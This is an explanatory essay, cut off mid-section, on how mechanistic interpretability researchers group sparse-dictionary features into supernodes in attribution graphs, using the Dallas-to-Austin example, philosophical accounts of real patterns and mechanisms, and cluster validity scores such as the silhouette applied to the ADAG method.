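# How to tell whether a grouping of model features is a real computational unit

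## What are groups of features, and why do researchers make them?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Researchers break a language model's internal activity into small pieces called features and estimate how these features affect one another on a given text. Because there are hundreds or thousands of features, researchers then sort them into a handful of named groups. The diagrams in published work, with boxes labelled "Texas" or "capital" and arrows between them, mostly show these groups. A box may represent a unit that the model really computes with, or it may just be a convenient way to draw the diagram. To tell which, readers need to know something about how features and groups are made.

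### Features and dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between token positions and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position with a large bank of artificial neurons. A model's activations are the numbers that pass through these layers on a given text. Many neurons make poor elementary units because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons.

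To get cleaner pieces, researchers train a second network, a sparse dictionary, on the model's activations. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library of that name, give the standard form. From a vector of activations $h$ the dictionary computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec},$$

where $f$ keeps every entry of $z$ at zero or above and $\tilde{h}'$ is an estimate of some target activations. Each entry of $z$ is one feature. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times or more, but training penalises non-zero entries, so only a few features are active at once.

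A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary trained to reconstruct the same activations it takes as input. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its features stand in for a step of computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind most of the methods described here, uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

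Features come without names, so a researcher labels each one by looking at the text excerpts on which it is most active and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words. Many features in late layers are best described by the token they promote, and researchers usually label these "say X". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label.

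### How an attribution graph is built and pruned

Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which by itself is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version that Ameisen and colleagues trained picked the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's errors back in as constants and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The output on that prompt then matches the original exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues state explicitly that this does not guarantee the copy uses the same mechanism.

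An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on that one prompt. Its nodes are the active features (each at a particular token position), the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of the source times the strength of its linear connection to the target. Since the procedure has frozen the other nonlinearities, the edges coming into a feature add up to the total input that the feature receives before its own threshold applies.

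Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, $A^2$ gives the influence along two-step paths, $A^3$ along three-step paths, and the total over all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

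The algorithm ranks nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of that influence, 80% by default. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The authors say they chose the threshold by hand, and it strongly affects the graph's size. On one prompt about an acronym, lowering it from 95% to 70% shrank the graph from 236 nodes to 27; the default gave 55.

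Published graph sizes vary accordingly. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that a graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, normally has 600 to 5,000 features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use graphs from the same model with about 585 features at one threshold and 40 to 80 at a stricter one.

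### The Dallas prompt

Nearly everyone in this literature uses an example about the capital of Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The answer seems to need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but a model could instead have memorised a similar sentence. We can't tell which happened from the output alone.

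Many of the features active on this prompt relate to capitals. Four respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Another is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and another responds to words for "capital" in several languages. These features have different labels, but they appear to do the same job on this prompt, so the researchers put them in a single group, or supernode, called "capital". They formed the groups "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin" in the same way.

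Grouping the features reveals a structure. "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". "Capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". Some "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to Austin that bypass "Texas". Each arrow between groups is a summary. For each feature in the receiving group, Ameisen and colleagues add up the normalised edges from the sending group. They then average these sums over the receiving features, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside their own group.

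The two-step structure has turned up in other models. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, published in August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report it for Gemma-2-2B, including the shortcut. The number of features in the structure is much less settled. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" on Gemma-2-2B, Patel and colleagues show a pruned graph of 42 features. Birardi and Paulo start from 1,182 features and place 458 of them in eight supernodes, while a hand-made version of the graph on the public website Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes. Some of this difference comes from different dictionaries and pruning thresholds. But the groups have much the same names in each case, so a "Texas" group can evidently stand for quite different sets of features.

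An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so what it implies about the original model is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by intervention, changing features in the original model and observing what happens downstream. There are three basic operations:

- Ablation sets a feature or a group to zero.
- Steering pushes it up or down, for example by multiplying its activation by a chosen factor.
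- Patching overwrites part of the model's internal state with values computed separately, often from a run on another prompt, and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there.

In the Dallas case, Lin (2025) steered the "Texas" supernode negatively on Gemma-2-2B and got "Albany", the capital of New York (*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group in Haiku and switched on "California" features they had found with a parallel prompt about Oakland, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

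Researchers also choose how much to change a feature's value when they intervene on it. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect their interventions capture only part of the underlying mechanism.

### Why so many features share a job

Researchers group features partly because a dictionary can split one concept across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all twelve. Every candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specialised as the dictionary grew, which is called feature splitting. Per-layer transcoders also produce duplicates, since a model may amplify the same information at successive layers. On an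 analogy prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, one per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer.

A single feature is often best understood as contributing part of a computational step, and researchers group features to try to reconstruct the whole step. If features are partial mainly because of feature splitting, the number of features in a correct group depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

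### Grouping by hand

In the original method, a researcher inspects features in an interactive interface and groups those that seem to play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues give no single rule for grouping. They group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges in the graph, depending on which aspect matters for their claim about the mechanism. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push downstream nodes in the same direction. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and did not try to measure how coherent their groups are, leaving readers to judge whether the groupings are sensible. Lindsey and colleagues likewise describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". However, they fixed their groups before running the interventions, which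 at least rules out adjusting a group to get a better test result.

Grouping features requires judgement, most clearly when a feature has more than one meaning. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. They reason that only its response to Jordan matters on a prompt about him. The Dallas graph has a milder case, a feature for law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues count it as a "Texas" feature because nothing in the prompt concerns law, but they note that its legal meaning could be important on another prompt.

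This policy seems reasonable for explaining one output. It also means that a supernode is a claim about a set of features on a particular prompt, and that the same feature may correctly belong to different groups on different prompts. Knowing what a feature responds to across a large body of text is therefore not enough to determine its group.

Grouping features by hand is slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating a graph takes a researcher one to two hours, and Birardi and Paulo cite about two hours for an experienced person. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually see the overall picture within one to two hours but must then validate it, and that they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. At one hour each, annotating them all would take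 one researcher three to four years of full-time work.

### Grouping by algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, both on the dictionary's decoder vectors and on the graph's edges, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. Three later approaches replace manual grouping in different ways.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses raw MLP neurons as features and groups those with similar attributions, meaning that similar prompt tokens drive them and they raise or lower similar outputs. Birardi and Paulo measure how the features in a graph respond to four or five probe prompts that vary the content of the original, then group the features by applying fixed rules to the pattern of responses. Patel and colleagues have a language model write a description of each feature and then sort the descriptions into named groups.

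*ADAG* is the one that relies on standard clustering, and it is a convenient place to define the terms. A similarity measure assigns a number to each pair of items. Arora and colleagues use cosine similarity,

$$k(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. They compute it separately for what drives two neurons and for what the neurons affect, set negative values to zero and take the harmonic mean, so that a pair scores well only if it is alike on both counts.

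A partition divides the items into *k* groups, with each item in exactly one group. The k-means algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Spectral clustering treats the similarities between items as link strengths in a network. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from that network to give each item a short list of coordinates, which puts strongly linked items close together, and then typically runs k-means on the coordinates.

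*ADAG* assigns every neuron in its circuit to exactly one group. An algorithm that must place every item has to group the irrelevant ones too. People who group features by hand usually leave some out. In 15 human-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues examined, people had grouped an average of 33.7 features into 6.6 supernodes and left the rest ungrouped. The language model in Patel and colleagues' own pipeline may also leave out a feature that looks irrelevant.

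Automated grouping also requires researchers to make choices. Arora and colleagues select *k* by hand and compare clustering methods at 16 and 64 groups. They also had to decide what their algorithm should aim for. They write that because earlier grouping had been manual, it was unclear in advance what properties a good supernode has.

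## What would it mean for a grouping to be correct?

Someone who calls the "Texas" group real could be making any of four claims:

- **Similarity.** The features in the group resemble one another more than they resemble features outside it, for instance because they are active on the same texts.
- **Stability.** The same group comes back when someone repeats the analysis with other data, another random seed or another dictionary.
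- **Shared role.** The features are interchangeable, so that swapping the values of any two would change nothing downstream.
- **Single variable.** One quantity, the group's macro-variable, settles everything the group does downstream, and it is also a variable in a true, simpler account of the computation. The theory of causal abstraction makes this claim precise.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose a small model has four pairs of features, and we know exactly how later layers use each pair. A pair is "similar" if its two features are active on the same texts, and "stable" if a clustering based on this similarity finds the pair again on fresh text.

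| Pair | How it works | Similar | Stable | Shared role | Single variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | $a$ and $b$ are always equally active; later layers depend on $a$ and ignore $b$ | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the summary leaves out $b$ |
| Split | $c$ is active on Texan cities and $d$ on Texan senators, never both at once; later layers depend on $c + d$ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opposed | $e$ and $f$ are active on the same texts in varying amounts; later layers depend only on $e - f$ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
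| Two-use | $g$ and $h$ are active on the same texts in varying amounts; one later feature depends on $g + h$, another on $g \times h$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The two-use pair can't be treated as a single variable, because values of 1 and 1 have the same total as 2 and 0 but a different product. A correct account needs two numbers to describe the pair.

Similarity and stability agree in every row, but they can also disagree. If features form a continuous series, each slightly different from the next, any cut produces two groups of similar features, but the cut may fall in a different place with each new sample. Conversely, an algorithm that must assign every feature to a group may put the same unrelated leftovers together every time.

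Arora and colleagues often saw real counterparts of the opposed pair: neurons with similar input attributions that push the output in opposite directions. They designed *ADAG* to keep such neurons apart, since mixing them would dilute the effect of steering the group. That is sensible for steering, but it would break up a group when the model computes with the difference between its members. *ADAG* would also have trouble with the split pair, because it gives a similarity of zero to two features that never appear in the same prompt's circuit.

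### Correct for a purpose

Whether to merge the opposed pair seems to depend on what the groups are for. Some researchers think the same is true of all clustering. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue in *Clustering* that clustering algorithms are hard to compare mainly because nobody can evaluate one without knowing why the user wants clusters and how they will use them.

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) lists thirteen properties that people may want clusters to have, including small differences within a cluster, large gaps between clusters, stability, similar sizes and agreement with an outside classification. Some of these conflict. A dense, connected region of data can contain points that are very far apart, and stability is often easier to get with fewer clusters than are needed to keep the differences within each one small. One of Hennig's examples is social class,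 which Marx defined by ownership of the means of production and others define by occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact. These are all real differences, and they sort the same population in different ways.

Hennig still holds that some groupings are better justified than others. He distinguishes clustering with a constructive aim, such as dividing customers into convenient market segments, from clustering with a realist aim, which is to find structure outside the researcher's control. Biologists, for example, often define a species by interbreeding but usually have only genetic data, so they need an argument that connects genetic similarity to interbreeding. That argument affects the choice of method. Members of a species can differ widely, so k-means, which penalises large distances within a cluster, is a poor choice.

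People who group features are in much the same position as the biologists. They have activations and edges, and they need an argument that connects these to the steps of a computation. Some of the properties they ask for have no such argument. For example, Arora and colleagues prefer groups of roughly equal size, so that one large cluster does not dominate the analysis. This helps the reader, but there is no obvious reason why a model should use about the same number of features for each step.

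Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true decomposition. An explanation of behaviour can treat a neuron's firing as a single component, while an explanation of the neuron treats it as a mechanism of ion channels, and neither level is more real. On this view feature splitting may not be a defect, since a coarse dictionary and a fine one could both be right. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more realist. It defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are, among other things, causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning they consist of real, physical entities.

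The disagreement may be smaller in practice than it sounds. A researcher can decide that groups should predict the results of interventions, but the model's behaviour then determines which groups succeed.

### Real if it compresses and predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) tied the reality of a pattern to this kind of success in *Real Patterns*. His first examples are pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Someone who knows the pattern can also predict the next dot better than chance.

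Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An arrangement of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, although the rule applies only to individual cells, which never move. An observer who thinks in terms of gliders can predict the grid with far less work, though they will occasionally be wrong when stray debris breaks a glider. A supernode could be real in the same way. Nothing in a transformer's architecture corresponds to "Texas", but treating the group of features with that label as a unit may make the model's behaviour much easier to predict.

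Dennett also considers a way to cheat, which is to give each picture a proper name and send only the name. The name looks very short, but a system with a name for every possible picture needs names as long as the pictures. A supernode that accounts only for the graph in which someone drew it is close to being such a name. It starts to carry information when it predicts something new, such as the result of an intervention or the graph of a related prompt.

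Which data the group compresses also matters. The echo pair compresses activations perfectly, since one number replaces two, but predictions based on it fail when someone changes $b$ alone.

But real patterns need not be unique. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer, and both get rich. Dennett accepts that two such patterns could disagree about particular cases with no deeper fact to decide between them. If so, the small hand-made grouping of the Dallas graph and the much larger automatic one could both be real. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which applies Dennett's idea to linguistic structure in neural networks, expresses a similar doubt that interpretability research will neatly settle which algorithms a network really uses.

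### Real if it is part of a mechanism

For philosophers who study mechanisms, intervention is central to deciding what belongs to one. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part's activity belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the activity changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the activity. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the test with a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. Silencing the right touch neuron should prevent the retreat, stimulating the neuron should cause it, and tapping the worm should make the neuron fire.

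Critics found a problem with the second half of the test. The worm's retreat consists of what its parts do, so nobody can manipulate the retreat first and then see whether the parts follow. Craver and colleagues therefore restated the test in terms of the input that starts the behaviour and the output that ends it. Four results together are enough to show that a part belongs:

1. Supplying the input while inhibiting the part alters or prevents the output.
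2. Stimulating the part produces the output.
3. When the input produces the output in the normal way, the part is active.
4. The part's activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and within an overlapping range.

The matching condition at the end excludes cases in which an experimenter forces a part to do something it would never do on its own. For example, extreme stimulation can kill a worm's touch neuron, but brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster and never kills it.

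Some steering experiments on language models look weak by this standard. Dictionary features never have negative activations, so the negative multiples that Ameisen and colleagues often used lie outside a feature's normal range. These experiments can show that the model is sensitive to a direction, but not, by themselves, that the feature does the same job at its ordinary values.

The four results are sufficient for membership but not necessary. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the blood plasma alone, so removing one may change nothing even though both belong to the mechanism. Removing one of two duplicate features could likewise have no effect. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test can therefore never show that something is *not* a component. This is a serious limitation for groupings, because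 anyone who proposes a group is also claiming that other features don't belong to it.

Even a perfect test of membership would not sort features into groups. The "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" features all lie between the prompt and the answer, so they could all pass. To separate them, a researcher has to choose a smaller step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas, and test for membership in that. Craver and colleagues hold that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some behaviour, and that there is no mechanism of the worm as such. So the mechanistic account, too, depends on what the researcher chooses to explain.

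### Summaries that carry over between descriptions

If different researchers can describe the same system in different terms, it would be useful to know which of their concepts must agree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about this. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the observables with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity $\Lambda$, but the two may use different latents. A natural latent satisfies two conditions:

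$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Mediation means that learning $X_1$ gives you no further information about $X_2$ once you know $\Lambda$. Redundancy means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either observable alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent.

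Suppose that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Bob's latent must contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. If Alice can work out her latent from either observable, it consists of shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob may use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of each one separately, which is the redundancy condition.

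The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias and flip it in two batches of 1,000. The second batch determines the median of the first to within about 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

For a supernode, $X_1$ and $X_2$ might be the activations of two halves of the "Texas" group, and $\Lambda$ might be how strongly the model represents Texas. If both conditions held, anyone who explained the same activations with another mediating variable could recover "Texas" from it. Two dictionaries share no features, though, so comparing them would require observables that both describe, such as the model's raw activations at two positions. A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only when the observables are independent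 given some quantity that each of them determines.

The conditions concern how information is distributed, which can differ from how the model uses it. The echo pair satisfies both conditions perfectly, although $b$ has no effect on anything. The split pair fails redundancy because $d$ is inactive when a text is about a Texan city, and we cannot tell from its inactivity whether the text concerns Texas. Feature splitting tends to produce groups like the split pair, such as the "say during" features.

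### Hypotheses, and how far they reach

All these standards may be too strict for a supernode. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses that later work can test. They ran their pipeline on 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting the resulting graphs were, read ten themselves and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers and streams were active after the words "the highway begins to follow the North", although the text had not mentioned water. When sampled further, the traced model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". A group used in this kind of search only has to draw a researcher's attention to something to test, and a bad group wastes only a little of their time.

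This modest view seems right for most supernodes when someone first draws them. But a test can support only the hypothesis it tests. Patel and colleagues' pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. These results are good evidence that the groups contain features that matter to the answer, but they leave the groups' boundaries largely untested. The results could easily have been the same if a group had included a few idle features like $b$ or missed some that belonged.

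A hypothesis about a group also needs a scope, meaning the prompts it applies to. Patel and colleagues tell their language model to match the level of detail to the prompt, so on the Dallas prompt, Texas might have its own group while several other Southern states share one. A question about Atlanta would presumably need different groups. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, group neurons over a whole set of prompts.

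A grouping can be right for one prompt and wrong for the model, or the reverse. The two-use pair acts as a single variable on any prompt where the feature that depends on $g \times h$ has no influence on the answer, but not across the model. In the split pair, only one feature is active on any given prompt, so grouping them requires comparing prompts.

Claims about the whole model therefore need evidence from many prompts, but even a large set of prompts may provide little evidence about a particular pair of features. *ADAG* averages the similarity of two neurons over only the prompts where both survive pruning. If both survive pruning on only one of a hundred prompts, their score comes entirely from that prompt.

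## Do quality scores pick out the right grouping?

Like researchers in many fields, people who group model features judge a grouping by giving it a score, and they use two kinds. A validity index rates a grouping from the similarities between its members. A label score rates how well a short description of a group lets a language model recognise the group's members. Both take little compute, and neither requires intervening on the model.

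### Validity indices

Perhaps the most familiar index is the silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For each item $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The item's silhouette is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score of the whole grouping is the average over all items. It runs from −1 to 1. An item near 1 is much closer to its own group than to any other, an item near 0 lies on a border, and a negative value means that the item is closer on average to some other group. A common rule of thumb calls an average above 0.7 strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak, although high values are harder to reach when each item has many coordinates.

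The Dunn index is a rival that uses only two distances, the smallest one between groups and the largest one within a group:

$$\text{Dunn} = \frac{\min\{d(i,j) : i, j \text{ in different groups}\}}{\max\{d(i,j) : i, j \text{ in the same group}\}}.$$

Suppose a model has four features and we want to split them into two groups. A position on a line summarises what makes each feature active. The positions are 0, 1, 10 and 11, so the first two features respond to similar inputs, and so do the last two. The four features' effects on some output are +1, −1, +1 and −1, in that order.

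Grouping neighbours scores very well, with an average silhouette of 0.90. The feature at 0 is 1 away from its partner and 10.5 away from the other group on average, so its silhouette is 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905. The feature at 1 gets 8.5/9.5, or about 0.895, and the features in the other group have the same two scores. But when all four features are equally active, the two effects in each group cancel. Someone who ablated either group would then see no change in the output and might conclude that its features do nothing.

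| Grouping by position | Silhouette from inputs | Dunn from inputs | Silhouette from effects | Total effect of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 0.90 | 9 | −0.50 | 0 and 0 |
| {0, 10} and {1, 11} | −0.45 | 0.1 | 1.00 | +2 and −2 |

If we measure distance by effects instead of inputs, the other grouping gets the higher silhouette. We could combine the two distances by adding the gap in position to $w$ times the gap in effect, but then the result depends on $w$, and the silhouette provides no basis for choosing it. The neighbours score higher when $w$ is below 4.5, and the features with matching effects score higher when $w$ is above 4.5.

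Despite this example, grouping neighbours can be right, since they could be an opposed pair whose difference a later layer uses. The silhouette from inputs is 0.90 whether the grouping is right or wrong, because it depends only on the positions.

Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022), in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, tested 52 quality indices on ordinary data. They searched for the grouping that maximises each index and compared it with groupings that experts consider correct. For many indices, the match was poor. On a dataset made of two round clouds of points, maximising the Caliński–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between group centres with the spread inside groups, recovered the clouds fairly well, while maximising the Dunn index mostly picked out outliers. On another dataset with two well-separated clouds, maximising the Dunn index recovered them correctly. Gagolewski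 and colleagues also note that, for a fixed number of groups, maximising the Caliński–Harabasz index is what k-means tries to do, so using this index to compare k-means with another algorithm favours k-means.

Two indices can also give their highest scores to the same grouping but score the other groupings very differently. Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, study 26 indices on 16,177 synthetic datasets with known groups. In one of their examples, the silhouette and the Dunn index are both highest for the true grouping. Across all the candidate groupings, though, the correlation with similarity to the truth is 0.77 for the silhouette and 0.04 for the Dunn index. If the true grouping had not been among the candidates, a researcher using the silhouette would have chosen a fairly accurate substitute, and one using the Dunn index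 would have chosen a much worse one. With supernodes, the true grouping is usually missing from the candidates, since there is little reason to expect any grouping a researcher tries to be exactly right.

In another example from Simpson and colleagues, k-means does better with three groups than with four on data that contain four, so even knowing the right number of groups would not guarantee a good grouping. They point out that the definition of every index includes an assumption about what a cluster is, and that anyone who uses the index adopts that assumption. Theorists have proposed axioms for such measures, but very different indices can satisfy them.

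Biologists often merge single-cell measurements from several laboratories, aiming to remove technical differences while keeping biological ones. Many have used scores based on the silhouette to judge how well a merging method works, but *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* finds these scores unreliable for that purpose. Rousseeuw meant the silhouette for comparing ways to cluster a single unlabelled dataset, while the biologists used it to assess existing labels across several datasets. Using it to decide whether a set of neurons is a step in a computation is arguably even further from its original purpose.

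### How ADAG forms and scores its groups

*ADAG* is a good test case because Arora and colleagues saw part of this problem and designed their similarity measure around it. They apply it to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. On each prompt, a neuron with activation $m$ gets two lists of numbers:

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

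Here $x_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th prompt token, and $y_j$ is the model's raw score for the $j$-th candidate output. The attribution profile estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each prompt token, and the contribution profile estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate's score. Both come from a linear approximation of the model around that prompt.

Let $p$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' attribution profiles and $q$ that of their contribution profiles, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the neurons on that prompt is the harmonic mean,

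$$S = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. In the four-feature example, neighbours have opposite effects, so $q$ and $S$ are both zero, and *ADAG* would not treat the neighbours as similar.

After averaging $S$ over prompts, the algorithm computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2},$$

where $S$ is now the table of averages for all pairs of neurons and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's total similarity to the others. This matrix is called the normalised Laplacian. Spectral clustering takes each neuron's coordinates from its eigenvectors for the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, where $k$ is the number of groups that the researcher has chosen.

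Arora and colleagues compared this design with eight alternatives on a set of questions about state capitals. Some alternatives replace the harmonic mean with an ordinary mean, and either set negative similarities to zero or rescale everything to lie between 0 and 1. Some use the unnormalised Laplacian, $D - S$. Three simply join the two profiles into one long list and apply a standard algorithm. The researchers computed three measures for each variant:

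- the silhouette, with distances taken from the profiles;
- the imbalance in group sizes, which is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean;
- the share of opposed pairs, meaning pairs of neurons in the same group whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate output.

The table gives each result for 16 groups and then for 64.

| Variant | Silhouette | Size imbalance | Opposed pairs |
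|---|---|---|---|
| **Normalised Laplacian** | | | |
| Harmonic mean (chosen) | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | −0.10 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean, rescaled | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.2% / 1.5% |
| **Unnormalised Laplacian** | | | |
| Harmonic mean | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.91 / 3.05 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 0.09 / 0.27 | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
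| Ordinary mean, rescaled | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.1% / 2.0% |
| **Joined profiles** | | | |
| k-means | −0.06 / 0.02 | 2.97 / 4.16 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward's method (repeated merging) | −0.08 / −0.05 | 3.28 / 5.18 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering | −0.17 / −0.18 | 3.81 / 7.12 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

The highest silhouette in the table is 0.27, for the unnormalised Laplacian with an ordinary mean and negatives set to zero. With 64 groups, 5.2% of the pairs within this variant's groups are opposed, and its size imbalance is 2.04, the value we would see if one group held about 27% of the neurons and the rest were equal in size. Arora and colleagues chose a different variant, which has a silhouette of 0.19 but almost no opposed pairs and the most even sizes. They made this reasonable choice because they wanted groups that they could steer and read easily. If they had gone by silhouette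 alone, they would have chosen a different grouping.

The comparison is also partly circular. The silhouette uses the same profiles as the clustering, so it measures how well each algorithm separated the neurons by those profiles, not whether the profiles capture the right thing. The share of opposed pairs has a similar problem. It favours the chosen design because the harmonic mean, by construction, gives two neurons a similarity of zero if all their contributions have opposite signs. This doesn't guarantee a good result. With the unnormalised Laplacian, the harmonic mean still produces groups in which 11.7% of pairs are opposed, probably because it leaves one large group of miscellaneous neurons.

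The scores don't help much in choosing $k$ either. Seven of the nine variants have a higher silhouette with 64 groups than with 16, but the gains differ a lot, and the ranking of the variants changes. The table has only two values of $k$, and Arora and colleagues do not argue that 64 is the true number of groups.

### Low silhouettes, large effects

A silhouette score of 0.19 is too low to count even as weak clustering by the usual rule of thumb, but some of the groups have large and specific effects. Arora and colleagues ablated their 64 groups one at a time on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability.

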